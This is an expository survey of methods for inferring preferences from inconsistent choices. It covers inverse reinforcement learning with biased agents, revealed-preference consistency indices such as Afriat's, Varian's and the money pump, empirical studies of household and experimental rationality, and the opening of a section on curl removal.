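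Mistaken beliefs can produce the same walk. Beth's detour leads past a closed noodle shop. She may have wanted noodles and gone on to the café only when she found the door locked. Evans and colleagues allow for this by giving the agent a probability distribution over states of the world, which it updates by Bayes' rule as it observes more. *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) addresses a related problem in robotics, where a person gives feedback on a robot's behaviour while misunderstanding how the robot's domain works. An algorithm that ignores the misunderstanding will misinterpret the feedback.

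### Inferring preferences and biases together

Evans and colleagues describe an agent by its utilities, its beliefs, its discount rate k, its noise level α and its type (no discounting, naive or sophisticated). They give each a uniform prior over a bounded range. For each agent on a grid of possible agents, they calculate the probability of the observed walk and multiply it by the prior to get a joint posterior over all these parameters.

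Under the posterior, Alice's walk has two possible explanations. Either her choices are very noisy, or she is naive and values the café somewhat more than the donut. Beth's walk has a third possible explanation, that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed. The unknowns also depend on one another in the posterior. If Beth believed the noodle shop was open, she must have valued it highly, but if she knew it was closed, her walk is no evidence of how much she likes noodles.

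The full model differs most from noise-only models on three walks by one agent, who ends up at a donut shop twice and at the café once. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the café trip as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, because the café trip was a detour like Beth's. This is only modestly above even odds, and it rises if the researcher chooses a prior that makes high noise less likely.

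The walkers were invented, so Evans and colleagues could not check these inferences against true preferences and compared them with human judgments instead. In the first experiment, 120 people were told that the agent knew the area and had gone to the café twice before. They then used a scale from 1 to 3 to rate four explanations of Alice's or Beth's walk. Giving in to temptation scored highest for Alice, ahead of wanting variety, preferring donuts and finding the café too far. Avoiding temptation scored highest for Beth.

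People who saw a walk without this background wrote their own explanations, 31 of them for Alice and 40 for Beth. They mostly wrote about mistaken beliefs or plain preferences, such as liking the second donut shop better than the first. The model also ranked these explanations above time inconsistency, because naive or sophisticated planning produces the walks only within a narrow range of utilities.

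In the third experiment, fifty people saw the three walks, and 54% judged that the agent preferred the café. Evans and colleagues count this as a majority that agrees with the model. But their reported margin of 7 points is about one standard error for fifty judges, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 40% to 68%, so the judges may well have been evenly split. The experiments show that people readily explain behaviour by temptation and ignorance, and that their explanations overlap with the model's. They don't establish that those explanations are correct, and Evans and colleagues called for a better standard than human opinion.

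### Harmful advice from a rational model

Hyperbolic discounting leaves open whose preferences count, since the person who plans to diet tomorrow and the one who eats the donut today have equal standing in the formula. Peysakhovich (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning with System 1 and System 2*, took a different approach, based on the psychological theory that behaviour results from a fast, automatic system 1 and a slower, deliberate system 2. Each system has its own reward function, r₁ or r₂, and overriding system 1 takes effort. The agent chooses the option a with the highest value of

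r₂(a) − ψ[r₁(a*) − r₁(a)],

where a* is the option with the highest system 1 reward and ψ is the cost of self-control.

Peysakhovich's example is a dieter choosing between a donut and a kale smoothie. The donut has a system 1 reward of 1 and a system 2 reward of −1, while the smoothie's rewards are 0 and 1. The donut's value is therefore −1 and the smoothie's is 1 − ψ, so she chooses the smoothie only if ψ is at most 2. When she chooses today for tomorrow, both systems discount the rewards, system 1 more steeply. With daily discount factors of 0.6 for system 1 and 0.99 for system 2, she commits to the smoothie if ψ is at most 2 × 0.99/0.6 = 3.3. A dieter whose ψ is between 2 and 3.3 therefore eats a donut today but orders a smoothie for tomorrow.

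Peysakhovich then placed simulated dual-system agents with a ψ of 5 in a small grid containing one donut and one kale smoothie. Agents that started far from the donut walked around it to reach the kale, while those that started nearby ate the donut. He gave their paths and the true discount rates to an ordinary IRL algorithm. The algorithm inferred that the agents liked donuts, because a rational agent that dislikes donuts would avoid them from any starting point. A designer who relied on this result would offer the agent a donut rather than nothing, which would lower its system 2 reward.

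IRL algorithms with the correct dual-system model found that only system 1 rewarded donuts. In one version of the model, the control cost is calculated as if future choices will follow system 1's preferences. In the other, it is based on the agent's actual future behaviour. Fitting the first version to agents of the second kind gave the wrong answer about donuts, but fitting the second version to agents of the first kind still put the preferences in the right order.

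This advice counts as harmful only if system 2's rewards are the agent's true utility, which Peysakhovich states as an assumption. The assumption is plausible for the smoker who wants to quit, but much less so for someone with an eating disorder, whose deliberate system forbids the food she needs. Someone therefore still has to decide which of the two sets of rewards in the model to serve.

### Learning the bias from data

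All these models require a researcher to guess the bias in advance, and a wrong guess can be worse than none. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. An algorithm that assumes hyperbolic discounting might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and a machine designed to help her could then delete her draft so that she can enjoy doing so again.

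Shah and colleagues tried to learn both the reward and the planner from behaviour. Any reward fits any behaviour if the planner can be anything, so they had to restrict it. They assumed that the agent plans in the same way in similar environments. This doesn't distinguish an agent that maximises a reward from one that minimises its negative, so they also assumed either that the researcher knows the rewards in some of the environments or that the agent is close to optimal.

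Their planner was a neural network that takes a map and a reward function and produces a policy. When they knew the rewards on some maps, they trained the network to reproduce the agent's policies on those maps. They then froze the network and adjusted the rewards on the other maps until its output matched the agent's behaviour there. When they knew none of the rewards, they first trained the network on simulated optimal agents, then adjusted the network and the rewards together.

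The test used 8,000 policies on random 14-by-14 grids, each with seven squares that carried rewards or penalties. The twelve kinds of simulated agent were an optimal one, naive and sophisticated hyperbolic discounters, a short-sighted one, an overconfident one, an underconfident one, and a noisy version of each. Shah and colleagues scored each method by planning optimally with the inferred reward and measuring what fraction of the maximum true reward the plan earned.

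| How the network's planner was obtained | Average share of the maximum reward |
|---|---|
| Trained to imitate an optimal agent | 67.0% |
| Trained to imitate a Boltzmann agent | 79.7% |
| Learned from the agent, with some rewards known | 89.5% |
| Learned from the agent, starting close to optimal | 86.4% |

Learning the planner therefore gained about seven to ten points over the Boltzmann assumption. When no rewards were known, the planner had to start close to optimal. Otherwise, the score fell to 2.6%.

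However, the network was a poor substitute for exact planning. With a truly optimal agent, an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with 86.9% for the network that had learned from known rewards. The exact planner assumes a near-optimal agent, but it also did well with naive discounters who made no random errors, scoring 96.1% against 91.1% for the learned planner. When the same discounters did make random errors, its score fell to 47.7%, while the learned planner reached 98.5%.

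Part of the reason is that an inaccurate estimate of the reward can still score well. An optimal planner in these grids mostly needs to know which square is best, and a biased agent reveals that square if it eventually walks there. The experiment doesn't show that assuming the agent is near-optimal would be safe where the details of the reward matter, or where, as with Alice, the agent never reaches what it values most.

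### When irrational behaviour reveals more

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, separated two effects that are easy to confuse: how much an agent's bias obscures its reward, and how much damage a wrong model of the bias does. They started from the Bellman equation, which a rational planner solves to find the value V of each state:

V(s) = max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a)[r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

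Changing different parts of the equation produces different biases. Replacing the maximum with a Boltzmann average gives a noisy agent. Shifting the probabilities P toward good outcomes gives an optimistic agent, and lowering the discount factor γ gives a short-sighted one. Transforming the reward r so that losses count more than equal gains gives a loss-averse agent.

Chan and colleagues then simulated these agents in twenty random environments with 64 possible reward functions, and used exact Bayesian inference with the correct model of each bias. Each bias except the one based on loss aversion had some strength at which inference was better than with a perfectly rational agent.

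A simple case from their proofs shows how this can happen. An agent chooses between an option worth 0 and an option worth 1, 2 or 3. A rational agent always takes the second option, so its choices don't reveal which value is correct. A Boltzmann agent with β = 1 takes it 73%, 88% or 95% of the time, so an observer who sees enough choices can tell the three values apart. But the observer must already know β, because choices alone are not enough to separate β from the scale of utility.

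Short-sighted planning can also make an agent's preferences easier to infer. In a driving simulation, a driver wants to merge into the next lane, and an observer has to infer which of four weights she puts on keeping up her speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way whatever the weight, so the observer learned almost nothing from them (0.004 out of a possible 1.39 units of information). The observer learned about half of the possible information from drivers who planned three steps ahead, because those who cared most about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road.

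The losses from a wrong model were much larger than these gains. When the observer treated biased agents as Boltzmann agents, the inferred rewards could be worse than the prior it held before watching them. One short-sighted agent, for example, walks to a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond its planning horizon. Under the Boltzmann model, this is evidence that the distant reward is not much larger than the nearby one. Modelling the right type of bias often avoided most of the loss, even when the assumed strength was wrong. Confusing two kinds of short-sightedness also did less harm than assuming Boltzmann noise.

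This result seems to conflict with that of Shah and colleagues, whose exact planner did well under a false assumption, because the two teams measured different things. Chan and colleagues scored the probability that the observer gave to the true reward function, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. An observer can be badly wrong about the reward function and still pick the right square to walk to. Both studies used only simulated agents, because nobody can look up a real person's reward function to check the answer.

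### Limited computation and attention

Some agents fail to get what they want because they can't work out how. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent that searches for a plan until it has used up a random budget of steps, carries out the partial plan it has found, and then searches again from wherever it ends up. In one of the paper's puzzles, an agent uses its only key on the door nearest to a blue gem, then finds that it needed two more keys that are now out of reach. The agent can no longer get the gem, but an observer who knows how it plans can still infer that it wanted to.

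Their algorithm keeps a set of guesses about the agent's goal and current plan, extends each plan only when the agent goes beyond it, and drops guesses that fit the agent's actions badly. In a pilot study with eight people, its estimates had a correlation of 0.89 with human judgments, compared with 0.51 for Bayesian IRL. The difference was clearest when an agent turned back to fetch a forgotten key. Bayesian IRL kept favouring the wrong gem, because Boltzmann noise gives an agent a fair chance of undoing its last few steps for no reason. The algorithm also identified the right goal in 79% of puzzles solved by five human volunteers, but choosing among three gems is far easier than recovering a utility function.

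*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) also infers the size of the budget. In its first example, an agent in a maze goes to an orange star rather than a blue one when both are easy to find, but goes to the blue star when the route to the orange one is harder to work out, though not longer. A Boltzmann model cannot explain the switch, because it makes the probability of a move depend on the move's true value and not on how hard that value is to discover. An agent with limited search can make the switch while preferring the orange star throughout.

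Their method averages the probability of each action over possible budgets. This takes little computation for algorithms that improve their answer step by step, because one long search includes all the shorter ones. In mazes, the method predicted 44% of an agent's moves, against 20% for a Boltzmann model, but the researchers had generated those moves with their own model. With human chess players it did only slightly better than the best existing approach, predicting 44.2% of moves compared with 43.8%. The inferred budgets rose with the players' ratings and with the time allowed for each move, which suggests that they measure something real about how people think.

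Two more recent papers deal with attention. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) builds on the theory that people make the best use they can of limited mental resources, and tries to infer the biases themselves. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers people who overlook something when they show a robot what to do. Someone carrying a cup across a room might not notice how close it comes to a laptop, and a researcher using standard IRL would conclude that she doesn't mind the risk. The paper's method collects more demonstrations that target the neglected feature, then fits separate attention levels to each set of demonstrations but one reward function to both. If an attention level simply multiplies the weight of its feature, though, the researcher can infer only the product from the choices, as with β, and so still needs some reason to think the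 person was fully attentive the second time.

Economists have a parallel tradition called dynamic discrete choice, which *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines with inverse reinforcement learning to infer both preferences and beliefs. The general approach has changed little since Evans and colleagues. Researchers write down how a particular error works, then search for rewards and errors that together produce the behaviour.

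### Why a cycle needs a model of context

Together, these models cover reversals over time, temptation, mistaken beliefs, short-sightedness and failed plans, but in their usual form, none can produce the canteen employee's cycle. Each assigns every option a single number, such as a discounted value or the result of a short search, and the agent picks the option with the higher number, give or take some noise. Even distorted numbers put the options in a single order. If the employee reaches for whatever is closest to the till, and that is always lunch C, the bias raises C's number in both of its comparisons. This would help explain why C beats A but make it harder to explain why B beats C.

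Preferences can form a cycle only if the value of an option depends on what the agent compares it with. Peysakhovich's formula makes the effort of self-control proportional to the pleasure forgone, but it can produce a cycle if the effort grows with the square of that pleasure instead. Take the coffee drinker who prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three and three to one. Suppose each lump gives her 1 unit of pleasure and takes away 1.5 units of health. Giving up one lump saves 1.5 units of health and takes 1 unit of effort, so she chooses the smaller amount. Giving up two saves 3 units of health but takes 4 units of effort, so she chooses three lumps over one. If health is what she really values, her true ranking is one lump, then two, then three.

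A different bias explains the same cycle. Suppose each lump adds 2 units of utility for taste and subtracts 1 for health, but she notices taste only when the cups differ by at least two lumps. She again chooses one lump over two, two over three, and three over one. Now her true ranking is three, two, one, so her first two choices are mistakes.

The employee's thirty choices can be explained in even more ways. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. The observed log-odds are about 2.2, 0.4 and 0.4, which add up to 3. A researcher could attribute the whole excess to a context effect in any one of the three comparisons and infer the utilities from the other two.

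| Comparison with the context effect | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| A and B | B, C, A |
| B and C | C, A, B |
| C and A | A, B, C |

All three models fit the thirty choices perfectly, but each ranks a different lunch highest. Another month of the same lunches would not help to choose between the models, so the canteen would have to change the context, for example by serving the two lunches on separate counters, and see which of the three proportions changes.

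## Revealed preference: measuring and repairing violations

Unlike the methods described so far, revealed-preference theory can test choices for consistency without a model of error. Some of its measures of inconsistency also yield a repaired utility function.

### What a purchase reveals

Most of the theory concerns shopping, where prices give information that a choice between two lunches doesn't. If a shopper buys one basket when another would have cost the same or less, she reveals that she likes the chosen basket at least as much. If the other basket was strictly cheaper, she reveals a strict preference, because she could have bought it plus a little more of something for the same money.

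Suppose on trip t she faces prices pᵗ and buys quantities xᵗ, so she spends pᵗ·xᵗ (each price times its quantity, added up). She reveals a preference for xᵗ over another basket xˢ if pᵗ·xᵗ ≥ pᵗ·xˢ, and a strict preference if pᵗ·xᵗ > pᵗ·xˢ. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) requires that no cycle of revealed preferences contains a strict one. A cycle with no strict preferences is allowed because all its baskets can have the same utility. The weak axiom (WARP) applies the same rule only to cycles of two baskets.

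The theory must also assume that the shopper always wants more of something. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, point out that a shopper who was indifferent between all baskets could have made any purchases, so without this assumption every record would pass.

### Afriat's theorem

GARP clearly has to hold if the shopper maximises a utility function. The economist Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that nothing else has to hold. According to his theorem, a record satisfies GARP exactly when there are numbers uᵗ and positive numbers λᵗ such that, for every pair of trips s and t,

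uˢ ≤ uᵗ + λᵗ pᵗ·(xˢ − xᵗ).

Here uᵗ is the utility of the basket bought on trip t. According to *A Rationalization of the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference* (2019), Hal Varian showed that λᵗ can be interpreted as the marginal utility of income, the extra utility one more unit of money would have brought on that trip. Each inequality sets an upper limit on the utility of another basket. If that basket would have cost 3 less on trip t, its utility must be at least 3λᵗ lower than uᵗ. If it would have cost 3 more, its utility can be up to 3λᵗ higher than uᵗ, but can also be far lower.

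Adding the inequalities around a bad cycle shows why they can't all hold. Every u appears once on each side and cancels, leaving 0 on the left and, on the right, a sum in which no term is positive and at least one is negative.

Without a bad cycle, the numbers always exist. Dziewulski and colleagues prove this by choosing them one trip at a time, and the idea is simplest when no two baskets tie in cost:

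1. List the trips so that, whenever the shopper revealed a preference for one basket over another, the preferred basket comes earlier. This is possible because there are no cycles.
2. Go down the list and give each basket a utility low enough to fit under all the ceilings from earlier trips.
3. Make λ for that trip large enough to put its own ceilings above the utilities of the earlier baskets. This is always possible because the earlier baskets were all too expensive on that trip.

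Suppose a shopper buys 3 apples and 2 loaves when an apple costs 2 and a loaf costs 1. Later, when both cost 1, she buys 1 apple and 3 loaves. On the first trip she spent 8 and the later basket would have cost 5, so she revealed a strict preference for the earlier one. On the second trip she spent only 4, and the earlier basket would have cost 5. Give the earlier basket a utility of 3 and its trip a λ of 1. The later basket, which was 3 cheaper on that trip, can then have a utility of at most 0. Taking 0, the λ for the second trip has to be at least 3. The utility of any basket of a apples and b loaves is the lower of its two ceilings:

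U(a, b) = min[3 + (2a + b − 8), 3(a + b − 4)].

On each trip, she chose a basket with the highest utility she could afford, which was 3 with 8 to spend on the first trip and 0 with 4 to spend on the second.

For longer records, a computer can find the numbers by linear programming, though they are far from unique. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), which treats Afriat's theorem as a form of IRL, notes that any increasing transformation of the utility function fits the choices equally well. Utility functions built from these numbers are always concave, which means roughly that extra units add less and less utility. The theorem therefore implies that whenever some utility function fits a finite record of purchases, a concave one does too, so the record can never show that the shopper's utility function is not concave.

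### Shrinking the budgets

Another shopper buys the same basket of 3 apples and 2 loaves at the same prices, but buys 2 apples and 3 loaves when the prices are swapped.

| Price of an apple | Price of a loaf | Basket she buys | Its cost | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 3 apples, 2 loaves | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 apples, 3 loaves | 8 | 7 |

Each time, she buys more of whichever good is more expensive, and the basket she rejects would have cost her 1 less. Afriat's inequalities would require each basket's utility to be lower than the other's, so no utility function fits. But GARP is a pass-or-fail test, so a shopper who overspends by a few pence fails it, as does one who wastes half her money.

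Afriat's efficiency index, also known as the critical cost efficiency index, measures how large the violation is. It multiplies every budget by the same factor e, and counts a revealed preference for xᵗ over xˢ only if e(pᵗ·xᵗ) ≥ pᵗ·xˢ. The index is the largest e (strictly, the supremum) at which the remaining preferences satisfy GARP. For this shopper it is 7/8, or 0.875, because her budget of 8 then shrinks to 7 and both strict preferences become ties. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) explains that a shopper with an index of 0.95 might as well have thrown away 5% of her budget.

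The same reduction repairs the utility function. With the smaller budgets in Afriat's inequalities, the two baskets must have equal utility, and with both λs set to 1 the construction gives

U(a, b) = min(2a + b − 7, a + 2b − 7).

Both her baskets have a utility of 0, which she could have reached for 7. Spending all 8 on 2 apples and 4 loaves at the original prices would have given her a utility of 1. Under this function, she wastes an eighth of her money on each trip. But if the budgets shrink by slightly more than an eighth, both revealed preferences disappear and the two baskets can have any ranking. The index measures the size of her error without identifying the trip on which she made it.

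Varian's index allows a different reduction on each trip and makes the reductions as small as possible overall. Here it is enough to cut one of the two budgets by just over an eighth, an average of about 6.25% over the two trips. Cutting the second budget keeps the preference for 3 apples and 2 loaves, and cutting the first keeps the opposite preference, so the two rankings tie. On a long record, separate reductions keep one very bad purchase from weakening the evidence from all the others. But they are harder to compute than Afriat's index, which a simple search can find by repeatedly halving the range of possible values.

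Afriat's index is the most widely used measure, but economists disagree about what its values mean. *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (2021) argues that the values are hard to interpret and recommends reporting several measures. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends the index by comparing the shopper to a firm that meets its production target at too high a cost. This comparison gives 0.875 a clear meaning, but it doesn't show whether 0.875 is high enough to trust the repaired utility function.

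### How much money a trader could extract

Another way to measure the shopper's inconsistency is to imagine a trader who does the opposite of what she does. The trader buys each basket on the day it costs 7 and sells it to her on the day she pays 8 for it. He makes 2 from her total spending of 16, so her money pump index is 12.5%. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, define it for a cycle of any length as

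Σ pᵗ·(xᵗ − xᵗ⁺¹) / Σ pᵗ·xᵗ,

where the basket after the last one is the first one again.

The money pump index adds up the losses at every step of a cycle, while Afriat's index depends only on the step that is easiest to break. Echenique and colleagues construct an example in which the two give almost opposite results. In one version, a shopper spends 0.1, 0.1 and 1 on three baskets. She buys the first when the second costs exactly the same, and the second when the third costs exactly the same, which reveals that each is at least as good as the next. She then pays 1 for the third when the first costs 0.01. The slightest reduction in her budgets breaks the ties, so Afriat's index is 1, the score for perfect consistency, but the money pump index is 82.5%. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), one of several recent papers that apply such consistency tests to language models, also warns that Afriat's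 index can equal 1 when GARP fails.

The money pump index does not provide a utility function. It puts a price on each cycle but doesn't identify which choices were mistakes. It is also laborious to compute, since only 26 shopping periods give about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. In a comment that shares the original paper's main title, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues showed that finding the average or median index over all cycles is computationally hard. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) revisits the problem using the same shopping data.

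*How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (2025) describes Mark Dean and Daniel Martin's minimum cost index, which is also measured in money but does repair the record. It is calculated by finding the cheapest set of revealed preferences to discard so that no cycle remains. For the shopper with two baskets, this means discarding one preference worth 1 out of the 16 she spent, or 6.25%.

### Deleting choices from the canteen record

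None of these measures works for the canteen employee, because the lunches have no prices. M. Houtman and J. Maks suggested a simpler repair in 1985: delete the fewest choices needed to make the rest fit one utility function. This method doesn't rely on shrinking budgets, which is why *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) uses it for survey answers.

With three lunches, there are only six rankings to check. We have to exclude ties, because otherwise equal utilities for all three lunches would explain every choice.

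| Ranking | Choices that fit, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 9 + 6 + 4 = 19 |
| C, A, B | 6 + 9 + 4 = 19 |
| A, C, B | 4 + 9 + 4 = 17 |
| B, C, A | 6 + 6 + 1 = 13 |
| B, A, C | 1 + 6 + 4 = 11 |
| C, B, A | 4 + 6 + 1 = 11 |

The best rankings, A, B, C and C, A, B, each require deleting eleven choices. Both put A above B, but C is the worst lunch in the first and the best in the second. If the employee had chosen B over C on seven days instead of six, A, B, C would have matched 20 choices and C, A, B only 18. One more day of choosing C over A would have reversed those totals. The method also finds only the order of the preferences, not their strength.

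Fitting nineteen of the thirty choices is weak evidence of a preference. Every choice fits either a given ranking or its reverse, so the best ranking always fits at least fifteen. If the employee had tossed a fair coin every day, the best ranking would still have fitted nineteen or more choices about 45% of the time. The record does contain evidence of a preference, but it is in the nine choices of A over B, which a coin would rarely produce, and the total of nineteen doesn't show it.

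### Counting better options

Deletion counts one mistake whether someone picks the second-best of ten dishes or the worst. The swaps index, from *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare* (Apesteguia and Ballester, 2015), instead counts the options on the menu that rank above the chosen one, which is one for the second-best dish and nine for the worst. The method uses the ranking that minimizes the total across all choices. When every menu has two options, as in the canteen, each mistake counts as one swap, so the results are the same as with deletion.

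Apesteguia and Ballester applied the swaps index to an experiment in which 128 people aged about 7, 11 or 21 each chose from eleven menus of bundles of two goods. Seventy were perfectly consistent. Among the rest, the swaps index ranked people much as deletion did (a rank correlation of 0.97), but it agreed less with Afriat's index (0.51). One participant's choices needed only two deletions but five swaps, because the mistakes were serious, while another's needed three of each.

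They also proved that the swaps index finds the agent's true ranking if, for any two options, the agent chooses the better one more often than the worse one across all menus that contain both. This condition is fairly weak, and Boltzmann choice and many other models of random error meet it.

Varian's index can fail even then, because it measures the size of mistakes in money. Suppose a diner truly prefers a dish that costs half her budget to one that costs 90% of it, and chooses the cheaper dish eight times out of ten. If the cheaper dish ranks higher, each of her two choices of the more expensive dish requires a budget cut of 50%, an average of 10% over the ten choices. If the more expensive dish ranks higher, each of her eight choices of the cheaper dish requires a cut of only 10%, an average of 8%, so the index is lower for the wrong ranking.

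The condition for the swaps index can fail too. Apesteguia and Ballester mention people who seldom choose a good dish because they seldom notice it. The smoker who wants to quit breaks the condition completely, because she never chooses the option she would endorse.

A low score also doesn't mean that choices are free of cycles. *Measuring Stochastic Rationality* (2023) objects that the swaps index largely ignores violations of stochastic transitivity. In the canteen example, suppose a colleague of the employee chooses A over B, B over C and A over C, each six times out of ten. The colleague's majority choices form an ordinary ranking, but twelve individual choices contradict it. The employee's majority choices form a cycle, yet only eleven individual choices contradict the ranking that fits them best. The index therefore rates the colleague as slightly less rational.

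Designing a better index can't eliminate such trade-offs. *Goodness-of-fit and utility estimation* (2024) calls an index accurate if it is zero only when a utility function fits, and continuous if small changes in the data never make it jump. No index can be both, because a sequence of records that satisfy GARP can converge to one that violates it, for example when a basket that was barely too expensive becomes just affordable. The index is zero for every record in the sequence, so a continuous index is also zero at the limit, where an accurate index must be positive. By these definitions, the Afriat, Varian and swaps indices are continuous but inaccurate, while the deletion index is accurate but can jump.

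### Choosing the least inconsistent formula

Predicting purchases at new prices usually requires a utility function with a simple formula. Halevy, Persitz and Zrill (2018), in *Parametric Recoverability of Preferences*, choose the one that conflicts least with the revealed preferences. For each shopping trip, they calculate the least money that would have bought something as good as the chosen basket according to the formula. They measure the conflict by the gap between that amount and what the shopper actually spent.

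If the shopper with two baskets had the utility function U = aˢb¹⁻ˢ, she would always spend a share s of her money on apples. The best-fitting s is one half, by symmetry. Her basket of 3 apples and 2 loaves then has the same utility as about 1.73 apples and 3.46 loaves, which would have cost 6.93 rather than 8, so she wastes 13.4% of her money on each trip. By Varian's index, no utility function can bring the average waste below 6.25%, so 6.25 points come from her inconsistency. The remaining 7.1 points come from the formula, and a more flexible one might reduce them. In an earlier version of the paper, Halevy and colleagues used this split to compare models of choice under risk.

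The methods differ in what they leave a researcher with:

| Method | What it minimises | Result for the shopper | Utility function or ranking? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afriat's index | One budget cut for all trips | 0.875 | Yes, but often many fit |
| Varian's index | Separate budget cuts | Average cut of 6.25% | Yes; here two rankings tie |
| Houtman–Maks | Number of deleted choices | 1 of 2 | Yes; here two rankings tie |
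| Money pump index | Nothing | 12.5% | No |
| Swaps index | Better options passed over | Needs a measure of their number | Yes, a ranking |
| Parametric recovery | Waste under a chosen formula | 13.4% with U = aˢb¹⁻ˢ | Yes, with a formula |

Every method that returns a ranking treats some choices as mistakes, selected to keep a total small. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a more cautious rule, under which one option ranks above another only if the agent never chooses the second when both are available. That rule would leave all three lunches unranked.

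### How inconsistent people are

Echenique and colleagues measured the inconsistency of 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in an American city between 1991 and 1993. They used checkout records of food purchases, totaled for each of 26 four-week periods. Of these households, 396 violated GARP at least once, but most violations were small. The typical money pump index was about 6% of food spending, or roughly $12.80 a month, and budgets had to shrink by only 2 or 3% to satisfy Afriat's test. Poorer, older and less educated households had somewhat larger violations.

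The researchers then tested whether errors in the prices could explain these results. They knew the shelf prices but had incomplete information about coupons, so they used the variation in coupon discounts to estimate the likely size of the errors. Errors of that size could explain every violation. About 5% of the violations became significant only when the researchers assumed errors a fifth as large. However, they acknowledge that their test is biased against finding irrationality. It also assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to a household on every trip. The violations are therefore small compared with the flaws in the data, but this doesn't show that the households were maximising a utility function.

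Experiments avoid the problem of unknown prices. In *Who Is (More) Rational?*, Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2014) asked 1,182 Dutch adults to divide points between two accounts 25 times. The budget and the exchange rate between the accounts changed each time, and each account was equally likely to be the one that paid out. Afriat's index averaged 0.881, meaning that budgets had to shrink by about 12% on average to remove the violations. People with low incomes scored 3.3 percentage points below those with high incomes, and older people scored 5.1 percentage points below younger ones.

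Among households with similar incomes, education and family structure, those where the person in charge of the finances scored one standard deviation higher also had 15–19% more wealth on average. This suggests that the index measures some ability that matters outside the laboratory. It doesn't show that consistency makes people richer, or that the utility functions behind the scores represent what these people value.

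*Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) used three accounts instead of two, and 50 choices per person. Only 16.1% of the participants satisfied GARP perfectly, though 63.1% had an Afriat index above 0.95. The third account matters because, with only two goods, anyone who violates GARP must also contradict some choice directly, by revealing a preference for x over y and then for y over x. With three goods, a person with settled but cyclic preferences could violate GARP without any such direct contradiction.

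Every participant in the experiment who violated GARP also directly contradicted one of their own choices, and for all but four people, removing the direct contradictions also removed the longer cycles. Dembo and colleagues conclude that models with complete but cyclic preferences can't explain their data. Slips or changing preferences seem more likely explanations, although cyclic preferences combined with slips could also produce direct contradictions. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, who found real cycles using response times, allowed for both cyclic preferences and slips.

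### Would random choices pass?

A person may pass GARP because the budgets gave them little chance to fail. For instance, if one budget includes everything in another, two purchases that each spend the full budget cannot violate the axiom. In 1987, Stephen Bronars proposed measuring a test's power by simulating shoppers who choose at random from the same budgets and counting how many fail.

The two budgets in the apples-and-loaves example make a weak test by this standard. Suppose a random shopper spends all 8 each time and is equally likely to choose any point on each budget line. A third of each line lies inside the other budget, and she violates GARP only if both her purchases fall there. This happens one time in nine, so a researcher would learn very little from seeing her pass. The 25 budgets in the Dutch experiment form 300 pairs, which give a random chooser far more opportunities to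 fail.

Echenique and colleagues applied Bronars's method to the American grocery data by simulating households that divided the real households' spending among the goods at random. On average, only three or four of the 494 simulated households violated GARP, compared with 396 of the real ones, so the real households strangely looked far less rational than random ones.

They reply that random behaviour is a poor benchmark for irrationality because, as Gary Becker argued in 1962, it can come close to maximising a utility function. A household that spends a random share of its budget on each good buys fewer units when the price rises, because the same money buys less. Averaged over many goods, this looks like a sensible response to prices. A better power test would compare the results with a realistic model of irrational shopping, but people can be irrational in many ways and there is no agreement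 on which to model. James Andreoni, Benjamin Gillen and William Harbaugh avoid having to choose by reversing Afriat's index so that it measures how close a consistent record is to violating GARP.

Someone who chooses badly can pass even a powerful test. In the Dutch experiment, a person who put every point into the same account would have had a perfect Afriat index, because those choices maximise a utility function that values only that account. But the accounts were equally likely to pay out, so that person would often have bought the more expensive one for no benefit. To detect such mistakes, Choi and colleagues added a copy of each person's choices with the accounts swapped, and tested the two sets together. The average index fell from 0.881 to 0.733.

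## Curl removal on a continuous space of states

Revealed-preference methods make a record of choices consistent by shrinking budgets or deleting choices. Curl removal instead splits every preference into two parts and keeps one. Aird described it for options that are points in a continuous space, where he could use the mathematics that physicists apply to magnetic fields and flowing water.

### Preferences as arrows

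Aird's first example is a plane with wealth on one axis and security on the other. At each point, an arrow shows which way the agent would like to move, and its length shows how strongly. The arrows always point at least slightly towards more of both. They are longest where security is low, and they turn towards wealth as security rises. Aird calls these arrows a preference vector field.

If the agent has a utility function u, each arrow points in the direction in which u increases fastest, and is longer where u increases faster. The field is then the gradient of u, written ∇u, with components ∂u/∂x and ∂u/∂y. Physicists call u the potential of the field. Adding up the part of each arrow that lies along a path gives the change in utility from the path's start to its end, so the total is the same for every path between the same two states.

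Some fields are not the gradient of any utility function. For example, the arrows of the field (−y, x) run anticlockwise around the origin. Its line integral from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) is π over the top half of the unit circle, −π around the bottom half and 0 straight across, so the field doesn't determine which of the two states the agent prefers.

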